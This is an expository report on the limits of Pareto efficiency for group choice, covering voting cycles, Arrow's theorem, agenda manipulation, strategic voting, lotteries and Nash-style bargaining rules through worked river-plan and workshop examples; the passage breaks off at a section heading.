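# Group choice among Pareto-optimal options and the limits of Pareto efficiency as neutral ground

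## What does Pareto efficiency settle, and what does it leave open?

Pareto efficiency is a standard for judging choices that affect more than one person. It comes from welfare economics, the study of how well people fare under different economic arrangements. It is named after the Italian engineer and economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. When one option is a Pareto improvement on another, economists say it *dominates* the other. An option is *Pareto-optimal*, or *efficient*, when no available alternative dominates it. The *frontier* is the set of all efficient options.

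Pareto efficiency is attractive because anyone can use it to recommend a change that helps some people and hurts nobody, without first deciding whose interests matter most. But most choices worth arguing about have many Pareto-optimal options, and moving from one to another makes somebody worse off unless everyone is indifferent between the two.

### Splitting a fixed sum

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have $90 to divide, and each wants as much as possible and does not care what the others get. Giving each of them $30 is efficient, because any other division of the $90 leaves someone with less than $30. Giving Ana all $90 is also efficient, because any other division takes money from her. In fact, every division of the full $90 is efficient. For one division to dominate another, it would have to give someone more and no one less, so its shares would add up to more than $90.

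A split of the $90 is inefficient only if it wastes money. If the three take $29 each and burn the remaining $3, they could all do better. But that doesn't mean they should prefer every efficient split to the wasteful one. Taking $30 each would be a Pareto improvement, while giving Ana all $90 would leave Ben and Chloe with nothing. There is always some Pareto improvement on an inefficient option, but a particular efficient option may not be one.

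Textbooks are frank about this. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, calls efficiency "orthogonal" to distributive concerns and notes that giving all the resources to a single person typically passes the test. The economist Amartya Sen made the same complaint in his Nobel lecture, published as Sen (1999), *The Possibility of Social Choice*: questions of distribution involve conflicts of interest, and the Pareto criterion leaves those out. The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2015), in *The most misleading definition in economics*, objected to the word "optimal" itself, which to an ordinary reader suggests a single best outcome. (The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied in the comments that to him it suggests no such thing.)

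Efficiency still eliminates most feasible options in many allocation problems, as Moulin also says. It eliminates none of the splits of $90 because there is only one good and everybody wants more of it, so there are no trades to make. But if Ben has all the coffee, Chloe has all the tea, and each prefers the other's drink, a swap helps them both, so efficiency rules out the original allocation.

### Two frontiers, one over goals and one over people

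So far "better" has meant better for somebody. Engineers and computer scientists use the same word and draw the same curve, but they mean better on some objective. *Multi-objective near-optimal necessary conditions for multi-sectoral planning* (2023) follows a standard definition, in which a solution is efficient when no other feasible solution does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The objectives might be cost and deaths, and the definition doesn't refer to people.

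This report calls that the *objective frontier*, drawn over measured goals, and calls the one drawn over how well each person fares by their own standards the *welfare frontier*. The two are easy to confuse because their logic is identical. Sen described that logic in his Tanner Lectures on the standard of living as a "dominance partial ordering". Applied to the things that make a life go well, it ranks one life above another if the first has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. Applied to different people's utilities, it is the Pareto principle. The ordering is partial because it leaves many pairs unranked.

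The objective frontier is the one that software can compute, and it does simplify a decision. *MultiZenoTravel* (2023), a benchmark for automated planning, puts the gain as one dimension: with two objectives, the user picks a point along a curve instead of anywhere in an area. Whether the right options are on that curve depends on how the two frontiers relate, and under one strong assumption there is a clean answer. Assume that every person's welfare depends only on the measured objectives and rises strictly with each of them. Then every point on the welfare frontier is also on the objective frontier. The proof takes two lines:

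1. If an option *x* is not on the objective frontier, some available *y* does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.
2. By the assumption everyone is then better off under *y* than under *x*, so *x* is not on the welfare frontier either.

The converse is false. Suppose a town has a dangerous road junction and two residents, Ana and Ben. Ana's welfare is the money saved (in millions of dollars) plus the number of deaths avoided. Ben's is the same, except that he counts each death avoided twice and adds 5 if an old orchard he loves beside the road survives. The town's engineers did not score the orchard.

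| Option | Money saved | Deaths avoided | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Roundabout | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Overpass | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Small roundabout, orchard survives | 6 | 5 | 11 | 21 |

For now, we leave out the last row of the table and assume the orchard doesn't matter. The signs, the roundabout and the overpass are all on the objective frontier, because each step down the table costs more and saves more lives. But Ana and Ben both prefer the roundabout to the signs, so the signs are inefficient for the people who live there, even though they are efficient on engineering criteria.

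The ordinary roundabout dominates the small one on the two measured goals, since it saves the same money and one more life. A program that reports only the objective frontier will therefore drop the small roundabout, even though it is Ben's favourite option. Both residents also prefer it to the overpass, which the program will keep although nobody should choose it. One unmeasured goal is enough to make the theorem fail in this way.

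The assumption probably does not hold often, but some failures matter more than others. Indifference does little harm. If some people do not care about an objective, an option can drop off the objective frontier while staying on the welfare frontier, but only when whatever dominates it is exactly as good for everyone. Opposed interests are more serious. A road contractor, for example, is worse off the more the town saves. Omissions like the orchard are also common. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on AI safety, treats it as well known that explicit objectives usually leave out things people care about.

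There is some evidence from real data too. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) used a German dataset of loan applicants to compute the lending policies that were efficient on two common measures, predictive accuracy and equal approval rates for creditworthy applicants in different groups. When they rescored those policies by the lender's expected profit and by an index of how fairly the groups fared, many turned out to be suboptimal. The new scores give only partly a welfare frontier, because they represent the applicants by an index that somebody had to choose, and the choice mattered a good deal. When the index measured how the worst-off group fared, policies with separate thresholds for each group could keep about 98% of the maximum profit, but when it measured the gap between groups, closing the gap entirely pushed profit below 75% of the maximum.

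### The river plan

A single example will serve from here on. A region must adopt one plan for managing a river, and the plan affects three *stakeholders*, meaning people or groups with something at stake whether or not they have a say. Each plan has a score for how well each group fares by its own lights, so the frontier here is a welfare frontier. (Treating "the farmers" as one person with one set of preferences is already a simplification.)

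| Plan | Farmers | City | Fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Q | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| R | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| M | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| N | 40 | 40 | 40 |

P is efficient because it is the farmers' favourite, so every alternative is worse for them. Likewise, Q is efficient because it is the city's favourite, and R because it is the fishers'. M is nobody's favourite, but it is efficient because switching to P would hurt the fishers, to Q the farmers, to R the city, and to N all three. N is inefficient because M is better for everyone. M is the only plan that dominates N, so removing M from the list would make N efficient without changing what anyone thinks of N.

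Efficiency rules out only one of the five plans, N, because every group ranks it below M. For now, the numbers should be read only as rankings. The farmers rank the plans P, R, M, N, Q; the city ranks them Q, P, M, N, R; the fishers rank them R, Q, M, N, P. These rankings are enough to find the frontier. They are also enough to hold a vote, though among P, Q and R each plan loses to another by two groups to one (Q beats P, P beats R, and R beats Q).

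### What the scores might mean

*Ordinal* preferences only rank the options. If the farmers' preferences are ordinal, their scores of 90, 50, 45, 40 and 10 could become 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 12, 11, 10 and 9, without losing any information. *Cardinal* preferences also include the size of the gaps between options. If the farmers' scores are cardinal, moving from M to P (a gain of 45) matters more to them than moving from Q to M (a gain of 35).

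We can test this claim by observing behaviour. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) explains that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used choices under risk to give such gaps a meaning. If the farmers are offered either plan M for certain or a coin toss between P and Q, those with these scores will take the toss, because it averages 50 and M gives 45. Critics, including the economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, replied that numbers obtained this way measure only a taste for gambling, which has no moral weight.

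Even if the test works, it applies to only one person at a time. Cardinal scores alone do not provide an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. With the original scores, P, Q and R tie at 150. If we divide all the fishers' scores by ten, their ranking and the gambles they would accept stay the same, but the totals become 141 for P, 105 for Q and 69 for R, so the farmers' plan, P, now wins clearly.

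The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry defines each kind of information by which changes to people's scores preserve it. With ordinal scores and no comparison between people, we can change each person's scores in any way that preserves their order. With cardinal scores and no comparison, we can multiply each person's scores by a positive constant and add any constant, choosing both separately for each person. To compare *gains and losses* across people, we must use the same multiplier for everyone. To compare *levels*, and so say who is worst off, we must use the same transformation for everyone.

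Utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of welfare, requires comparing people's gains and losses, while a rule that favours the worst-off person requires comparing people's levels of welfare. Harsanyi shows that anyone who accepts cardinal scores and comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of gains. If a farmer and a fisher are equally well off when both score 10, and equally well off when both score 90, then going from 10 to 90 is worth the same to both.

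Economists have disputed whether such comparisons make sense since the 1930s. Lionel Robbins, whom Sen quotes, held that "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and Arrow built his theory of social choice on the view that comparing people's utilities is meaningless. Sen replied that few people have trouble accepting that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Since that judgement needs no exact scale, Sen argued for *partial comparability*, which allows a range of exchange rates between people's utilities and draws only the conclusions that hold across the whole range.

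Most readers will doubt that a blanket denial of interpersonal comparisons survives the Nero case, and they are probably right. But the river case is less clear-cut. In a move from R to P, the farmers and the city each gain 40 and the fishers lose 80. If the units match, the total is unchanged, and even slight doubt about the exchange rate leaves the question open. A move from M to P is easier to judge. The farmers gain 45, the city gains 5, and the fishers lose 35, so P has the higher total unless a fisher's point is worth more than about 1.4 of anyone else's. Rough comparisons settle some pairs of options on a frontier but not others.

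Harsanyi was more optimistic than Sen about comparing people's gains from ordinary goods. People make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and these judgements can be wrong without being meaningless. He conceded that cultural goods can be harder, since an outsider may have no way to tell whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art greatly enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. The fishers' case is an ordinary one if they stand to lose part of their catch, but it is closer to the abstract art if they stand to lose a way of life that nobody in the city shares.

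One way around the difficulty of comparing states of mind is to compare something observable, such as income, health or what people are able to do. Sen also had a moral reason for this, because people who have been poor for a long time often come to want less, and a measure of satisfaction then understates what they lack. But comparing people this way requires a value judgement about how much health is worth how much income. Moulin objects that any such index imposes the same tradeoffs on every citizen, including those who would happily take a dangerous job for the pay.

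### Compute the frontier and let people choose

Designers of AI systems have recently proposed a division of labour that seems to avoid all this, in which the machine computes and shows the frontier and people choose from it. An epidemic-control tool in *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) finds efficient policies for a range of weights on two objectives and forecasts the costs of each, so that policymakers can compare them and choose. Gupta and colleagues want all the stakeholders to see the full set of efficient policies and decide jointly, and *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) suggests that policymakers could put simulated options to their constituents for a vote. Some safety researchers favour systems that do not model human preferences, for reasons of their own. But the proposal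 does not include a way to make the choice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which plots a frontier of lending rules for a bank and its customers, says its framework has "no principled solution" for picking the tradeoff and is valuable because it gets stakeholders to discuss the sacrifices they cannot avoid. The farmers, the city and the fishers would still have to pick one of P, Q, R and M, and the obvious thing to try is a vote.

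## Can a group choose a frontier point by voting?

When the farmers, the city and the fishers vote on the river plans two at a time, Q beats P, P beats R, and R beats Q. This is a *majority cycle*, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The compromise plan M loses to all three, because each of them gives two stakeholders at least 50 and M gives those same two 45.

So before the group can vote, someone has to set the *agenda*, meaning which options the group votes on and in what order. Suppose the group votes between two of the plans P, Q and R, and then between the winner and the third. If everyone votes for the plan they like better in each round, the plan held back for the second round always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three plans chosen.

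### How a majority can leave the frontier

A new plan, D, gives the farmers 9, the city 85 and the fishers 45. Everyone is worse off under D than under Q, which gives them 10, 90 and 50. The group starts with Q as the current plan and holds three votes.

| Vote | In favour of the change | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Q with R | Farmers (10 to 50), fishers (50 to 90) | City (90 to 10) |
| Replace R with P | Farmers (50 to 90), city (10 to 50) | Fishers (90 to 10) |
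| Replace P with D | City (50 to 85), fishers (10 to 45) | Farmers (90 to 9) |

Each change wins by two votes to one, but the group ends at D, which all three members like less than the plan they started with. A fourth vote between D and Q would go unanimously to Q, so D is the final result only if the agenda stops there.

It also works only on voters who don't look ahead. In the last round, D would beat P but lose to Q or R. A farmer who sees this will treat a second-round vote for P as a vote for D, and will back R instead. Reasoning the same way in the first round, the farmers and the fishers choose R over Q, and R then wins the remaining rounds. The group stays on the frontier, but its choice of R depends on the order of the votes.

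A simpler remedy is to remove D from the ballot, which anyone who has computed the frontier can do. Majority voting among P, Q, R and M cannot end at a dominated plan, but it can still cycle.

Cycles need not be common. Three voters can rank three options in 216 combinations without ties, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of social choice theory notes that cycles become probable with many voters if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. River plans that each favour a different pair of stakeholders are prone to cycles.

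### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies in comparing plans two at a time, and some other method would turn the three rankings into a sensible ranking for the group. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked which methods could do this while meeting a few modest-looking conditions. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them, there are five:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
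- *Social ordering*: the method produces a full ranking of the options, from better to worse. Ties are fine and cycles are not.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where people put any third option.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group must always follow, whatever the others want.

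Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method meets all five. Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering.

The proof uses *decisive* sets of people. A set is decisive if the group must rank one option above another whenever every member of the set does, however everyone else ranks them. Weak Pareto makes the set of all voters decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating this step leaves a single decisive person.

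1. Power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose the members of a set G get their way on *x* over *y* when everyone else prefers *y*. Take two other options, *a* and *b*. Let G's members rank the four *a*, *x*, *y*, *b*, and let everyone else put *a* above *x*, and *y* above both *x* and *b*, with *a* and *b* in any order. Everybody prefers *a* to *x* and *y* to *b*, so the group does too. The group also puts *x* above *y*, because G gets its way there. To avoid a cycle, the group must put *a* above *b*. By independence, it must do so whenever G's members prefer *a* to *b*, whatever the other rankings look like. (Small variations cover the cases where *a* or *b* is the same option as *x* or *y*.)

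2. A decisive set with two or more members contains a smaller one. The river rankings are enough to show how. Suppose the farmers and the city are decisive together. Both prefer P to R, so the group must put P above R. If the group ranks Q at least as high as P, then Q is above R, which only the city wants. If the group ranks Q below P, then P is above Q, which only the farmers want. Either way one stakeholder has prevailed against the other two, and by step 1 that stakeholder is decisive about everything.

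Any larger decisive set splits in the same way, so with a finite number of voters the process ends at a dictator.

The second step uses only P, Q and R, which are all on the frontier, so removing dominated plans beforehand leaves the conflict untouched. Deleting the dominated plans and then ranking the rest does not escape the theorem either, because the method as a whole violates independence. No surviving plan is unanimously preferred to another, so weak Pareto does not constrain their ranking, and it is easy to meet the other conditions on those plans alone. Alphabetical order, for example, does so consistently while ignoring everyone's preferences. It ranks P ahead of Q, but if everyone comes to prefer some third plan to P, then P is deleted and Q moves ahead of it, although nobody has changed their mind about P and Q.

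Arrow called his conditions value judgments, so a group can reasonably ask which of them it could do without. In the second edition of his book, he defended social ordering by arguing that a choice should not depend on the path taken to it, and the path from Q to D illustrates his concern. The known ways of weakening the ordering condition tend to give some members a veto. The most promising conditions to relax are unrestricted domain and independence.

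### Policies with several dimensions

Unrestricted domain looks like the easier condition to drop, since most logically possible rankings are ones that nobody holds. When selfish people divide money, for instance, no one prefers a smaller share, and Arrow agreed that in such cases a method need not work for people who do. Even with this restriction, majority rule can't settle on a split. However Ana, Ben and Chloe divide their $90, at least one of them has money that the other two could vote to take and share, so every split loses to another.

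The same thing happens in many policy problems. Suppose the region must decide how many millions to spend on flood walls and how many on wetlands. The farmers' ideal is 0 on walls and 3 on wetlands, the city's is 6 and 3, and the fishers' is 3 and 9. Each stakeholder prefers budgets closer to its ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a chart with walls on one axis and wetlands on the other. The efficient budgets form the triangle whose corners are the three ideals.

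The budget (3, 5) is inside the triangle. Suppose it faces a vote against (3, 1.2), which sharply cuts spending on wetlands. The farmers and the city are each about 3.6 away from the first budget and 3.5 away from the second, so both vote for the cut, and the fishers' distance grows from 4 to 7.8. But all three would have preferred (3, 3) to the winning budget, so a single vote has taken the group off the frontier without anyone planning a long agenda.

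In 1967, the economist Charles Plott worked out when majority rule avoids this. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, states the result for an odd number of voters who each prefer policies closer to their ideal. If no two voters share an ideal, a policy can be unbeatable only if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. With three voters, the ideals must lie on a straight line. Even if preferences fit this pattern, a slight change in one voter's ideal would usually break it.

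Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that when the pattern fails, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. If the voters always vote for the option they like better, someone who knows their preferences and controls the agenda can lead them to any policy he chooses. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences and pointed out that agendas can reach "even Pareto dominated points".

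Miller thinks people have been too quick to conclude that anything can happen under majority rule. His argument uses the *yolk*, which marks the rough centre of opinion. A median line is a line through the policy space with no more than half the voters' ideals on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A policy can only beat another if it is no more than two yolk radii further from the centre. When the yolk is small, an agenda needs many steps to lead far away, and to make the most of each step it has to jump back and forth across the space, which voters might notice. Miller adds that several plausible processes, including far-sighted voting under ordinary amendment rules, lead to policies that are on the frontier and within four yolk radii of the centre.

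Institutions also restrain majorities, for example by letting them vote on one issue at a time. The outcome on each issue is then the median voter's preferred level, with as many people wanting more as wanting less. In the budget example, the medians are 3 for walls and 3 for wetlands. But the region could instead vote first on total spending and then on the difference between the two items. The stakeholders' ideal totals are 3, 9 and 12, so the median is 9. Their ideal differences (walls minus wetlands) are −3, 3 and −6, so the median is −3. The result is 3 for walls and 6 for wetlands. The fishers gain and the farmers and the city lose, only because the region divided the same budget into different issues. Voting issue by issue makes the outcome stable, but the choice of issues is part of the agenda.

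### The flying club

Theorems about agendas assume that people vote in a particular way. Michael Levine and Charles Plott were able to test this assumption in a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to vote on which aircraft to buy. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, recounts that the club adopted an agenda designed to produce the fleet that one member wanted most, and that no other member knew about the design. The club chose that fleet, even though the theory behind the agenda was untested and the designer knew little about the other members' preferences.

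The club might have chosen that fleet anyway, so Levine and Plott circulated a questionnaire about members' preferences and recreated the problem in a laboratory. They replaced the fleets with fewer options, labelled with letters so that feelings about aeroplanes could not interfere, and paid each participant according to which option the group chose. Participants knew only their own payments, which gave them roughly the preferences that club members had reported, with some changes that made the group's choice harder to influence through the agenda. The agenda was mathematically identical to the club's. When the experimenters changed the agenda but kept the payments the same, the groups' choices changed. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, concluded that how options are grouped for a committee's consideration has a major and predictable influence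 on what it chooses.

The laboratory result is stronger evidence than the anecdote. Plott acknowledged that attributing the club's decision to the agenda requires assuming that the members had preferences close to those in the experiment and voted in the same way as its participants. He called the confidence one places in these assumptions an "unavoidable matter of subjective judgment". In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) also cautioned that controlling the agenda was enough to control the decision only within a range of circumstances, and that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

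Requiring unanimity would prevent such manoeuvres. The city would refuse to leave Q for R, so the group could never reach D. But the group could also never leave P, or any other efficient plan it started from. If there is no current plan, the outcome depends heavily on what happens when the parties fail to agree. Plott and two colleagues studied committees of airlines that had allocated take-off and landing slots at four busy American airports by unanimous agreement since 1968. In laboratory versions of these committees, groups with identical preferences reached different allocations when the experimenters changed the consequences of deadlock. Airlines that should have expanded on economic grounds never did, and inefficient ones kept their slots.

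### Honest ballots

The *Borda count*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, relies on voters to report their preferences truthfully. Each voter gives one point to the option at the bottom of their ranking, two to the next and so on, and the option with the most points wins. On the four frontier plans, P, Q and R get 8 points each and M gets 6. Suppose the group breaks ties alphabetically, so that P wins. The city would rather have Q. If it pretends to prefer M to P, then P falls to 7 while Q and R still have 8. Q now wins the tie-break, so the city gains by lying.

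Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem extends beyond Borda's method. If a voting rule accepts all possible rankings, always names exactly one winner, and can produce at least three different winners, then either the rule is a dictatorship or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem guarantees only that such situations exist. A voter may not recognise one, because finding a profitable lie can take detailed knowledge of other people's ballots and a lot of calculation. For some rules the calculation is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast in every case when there are many options. This difficulty gives some protection against such lies in a large election, but the river has only three stakeholders, and a published welfare frontier would show each of them exactly how the others rank the plans,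 so the city could find its lie in about a minute.

### When the frontier is a line

Majority voting works well when preferences are *single-peaked*. This means the options can be put in a line so that each person has a favourite position and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option. Against any option to its left, it wins the votes of the median voter and everyone further right, who together are a majority. The same reasoning applies in reverse to options on its right.

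The road junction from the previous section is an example if we leave out the orchard. Warning signs, the roundabout and the overpass form a line from cheapest to safest. Ana's favourite is the roundabout and Ben's is the overpass. A third resident, Chloe, cares mostly about the money and prefers the signs, then the roundabout, then the overpass. Ana and Ben vote for the roundabout over the signs, and Ana and Chloe vote for it over the overpass, so it wins in whatever order the town takes the votes. Nobody gains by lying. If Ben claimed to want something even more expensive than the overpass, the median would not move, because he is already on the expensive side of it.

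This case has some practical importance because two measured goals give a frontier that is a curve. Suppose the curve bows outwards, people care only about the two goals and want more of both, and everyone likes a mixture of two budgets at least as much as the worse of them. Then nobody's welfare can fall and then rise along the curve, and the median argument holds. A third goal turns the curve into a surface and brings back the problem that Plott and McKelvey found. An unmeasured concern such as Ben's orchard also brings it back, because it adds a dimension missing from the chart.

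P, Q and R cannot form such a line. The middle option of three would be no one's least favourite, but the fishers like P least, the farmers like Q least, and the city likes R least. Some theorists hope that discussion can help by getting people to agree on the main issue, even if they still disagree about the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence from deliberative polls, which record participants' preferences before and after discussion, is consistent with this but needs further work. It is hard to see how discussion could help the river stakeholders, because they already understand the issue, which is that each plan benefits two of them at the expense of the third.

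Even where the median rule works, it ignores how much anyone cares. If the overpass would save Ben's life and the others were nearly indifferent, the roundabout would still win.

### Counting places

The Borda count seems to do better here, because a voter who puts Q first and P last gives Q a bigger advantage than one who puts them next to each other. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it forbids any attention to the intensity of preferences. He replaces it with a weaker condition, under which the group's ranking of two options may also depend on how many others each voter places between them. The Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies both this condition and several axioms that almost all familiar rules meet. Maskin's proof assumed a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025),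 in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that small changes in preferences should not have an outsized effect.

There is a good case for relaxing independence. The philosopher Gerry Mackie pointed out that in the American presidential election of 2000, Arrow's condition would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. But the number of places between two options is a poor measure of intensity, because it depends on who drew up the list. The table below gives the Borda scores on the frontier plans, then with D added, and then with a different newcomer, E, which gives the farmers 11 instead of 9 and is otherwise the same as D. (The fishers are indifferent between M and either newcomer, so those plans share the points.)

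| Plan | Frontier plans only | With D | With E |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Q | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| R | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| M | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Newcomer | | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Adding D breaks the three-way tie and makes Q the winner, although everyone prefers Q to D. The city now ranks Q two places above P instead of one, even though its preference between Q and P has not changed. A city official who understood the count would therefore have good reason to propose D. Deleting dominated plans before the vote prevents this tactic, but it does not remove E, which is efficient because the farmers slightly prefer it to Q. Adding E still eliminates P from the tie. Maskin's theorem takes the list of options as given, whereas the river stakeholders would first have to argue over what to include.

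Awarding points by rank is a crude substitute for using the scores themselves. A rule that used the scores could distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, but it would have to compare scores across people or find a way to avoid this.

### Drawing lots

A group that cannot agree on P, Q or R could pick one at random. If each plan has a one-third chance, each stakeholder has an equal chance of scoring 90, 50 or 10, for an average of 50. M gives everyone 45 for certain. If the scores reflect which gambles people would accept, all three stakeholders prefer the lottery to M, so M is no longer efficient once lotteries are among the options.

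Lotteries also encourage honesty. Suppose each stakeholder writes down a favourite plan and one of the three slips is drawn at random. A slip matters only if it is drawn, and its author then gets the plan written on it, so nobody has a reason to lie. The chosen plan is always somebody's favourite and therefore efficient, at least when that favourite is unique. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only rules in which the ballots alone determine the winner. Drawing slips is also safer than giving every listed plan an equal chance. Adding the near-copy E to an equal lottery over P, Q and R would raise the city's average to 58.75 and cut the farmers' to 40.25.

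The draw is fair beforehand because the stakeholders have equal chances, but afterwards one has 90, another has 50 and the third has 10. To fishers who have lost their livelihood, it is little consolation that the farmers might have lost theirs instead. Someone who cares about how fair the outcome is may reasonably prefer M. If the group faced the same decision every year and could switch plans cheaply, it could take P, Q and R in turn and let the inequality even out, but it can't do that with a dam.

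Whichever plan the lottery picks, a majority would prefer another. If it picks P, for example, the city and the fishers would both rather have Q. The lottery therefore settles the matter only if the stakeholders bind themselves beforehand to accept the result. The fishers have to decide whether an average of 50 is worth a one-in-three chance of 10, and anyone who advises the group has to decide whether that average is the right measure.

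## Can a formula for fairness pick the point?

The stakeholders would not have to vote on the plans if they agreed beforehand on a formula for choosing one directly from the scores. Economists have proposed many such formulas. The four best known, the utilitarian, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, often pick different options.

### Four ways to share a workshop

Suppose Ana and Ben own a workshop that only one of them can use at a time, and they have to divide the next 100 days. Each day is worth 1 point to Ana. Ben's first day is worth almost 1 point, but he gradually runs out of things to make, and his hundredth day would be worth almost nothing. All 100 days would give Ana 100 points or Ben 50. If Ana scores u₁, the most that Ben can score is

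u₂ = 50 − u₁²/200

and this curve is their frontier.

The *disagreement point* (d₁, d₂) is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement. Here the workshop would stay locked and both would score 0. A party's *aspiration payoff* is the most it could get from any agreement that gives nobody less than they would get without one. Ana's is a₁ = 100 and Ben's is a₂ = 50.

| Rule | What it maximises | Scores (Ana, Ben) | Days for Ben |
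|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | u₁ + u₂ | (100, 0) | 0 |
| Nash | (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) | (57.7, 33.3) | 42.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smaller of (u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | (61.8, 30.9) | 38.2 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ | (41.4, 41.4) | 58.6 |

With more than two parties, the formulas use the sum, the product or the smallest value across all of them. Every rule except the utilitarian one excludes options that leave anyone below the disagreement point.

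The utilitarian rule gives Ana the whole workshop because every day is worth more to her than to Ben. The Nash rule sets the split at the point where one more day for Ana would raise her gain by the same percentage (about 1.7%) as it would cut Ben's. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each gets 61.8% of the most they could have gotten, and under the egalitarian rule, each gets the same number of points. All four splits are efficient, so the Pareto criterion can't be used to choose among them.

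### Nash's axioms

Economists usually defend a rule by listing some principles, or *axioms*, and proving that no other rule satisfies them all. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started this tradition. He wanted to work out what two "highly rational" people with equal bargaining skill should each expect to get. His axioms, in the modern form given by Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, are:

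- *Pareto optimality*: the parties choose an efficient option.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same score.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero of one party's scores does not change the actual agreement.
- *Contraction independence*: if some options disappear but the one the parties would have chosen is still there, they still choose it.

(Nash's followers often call the last one "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it is a different condition from Arrow's.)

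The proof is short enough to run on the workshop.

1. Divide Ana's scores by 57.7 and Ben's by 33.3, so that the Nash split becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this.
2. In the new units, no available split has scores that add up to more than 2. The frontier touches the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 at (1, 1) and bends away below it on both sides.
3. Now pretend that Ana and Ben could have any pair of scores adding up to 2 or less. This larger problem looks the same from both sides, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require (1, 1).
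4. Take away the pairs they can't really have. (1, 1) is still available, so by contraction independence it is still the choice.

Most critics object to the last step. Nakamura (2025) argues that bargaining power can shift a great deal when options disappear, yet the axiom requires the outcome to stay the same. Suppose the insurer will not let Ana use the workshop for more than 57.7 days. The Nash split is still available, so it doesn't change. But it now gives Ana the most she could get, while Ben, whose maximum hasn't changed, gets only two-thirds of his. The new limit does change the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, which moves to (45.7, 39.6).

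Nash's defence was that if two people would settle on a bargain with many others available, they should be willing to promise not to pursue some of those others. This is fairly persuasive as an account of how rational people bargain, but weaker as a standard for an arbitrator. *Fair Bargains* quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore's view that people who read the axioms as criteria for fair arbitration have misunderstood Nash.

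Later work supports reading the rule as a prediction. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns proposing how to split something, and delay costs them both. Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that as the two become more patient, the split they agree on approaches Nash's. But what patient people would extract from each other need not be fair. The Nash rule also gives a party less for being cautious. Kıbrıs imagines a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating the tariff it may keep on European goods. If both sides are neutral about risk, the Nash rule sets the tariff at half the maximum. If the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff falls to a third, because the country has more to fear from a breakdown. (The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule cuts it to 0.38.)

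So a party can gain by appearing less averse to risk than it is. If Ben pretended that every day was worth the same to him, the Nash rule would give him 50 days instead of 42.3, and his true score would rise from 33.3 to 37.5. Kıbrıs reports that, more generally, when everyone knows how the parties rank the options but not how they feel about risk, each does best under the Nash rule by claiming to be as indifferent to risk as is believable. When there is a single good to share, their false claims cancel out and they split it equally.

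### When there is more to share

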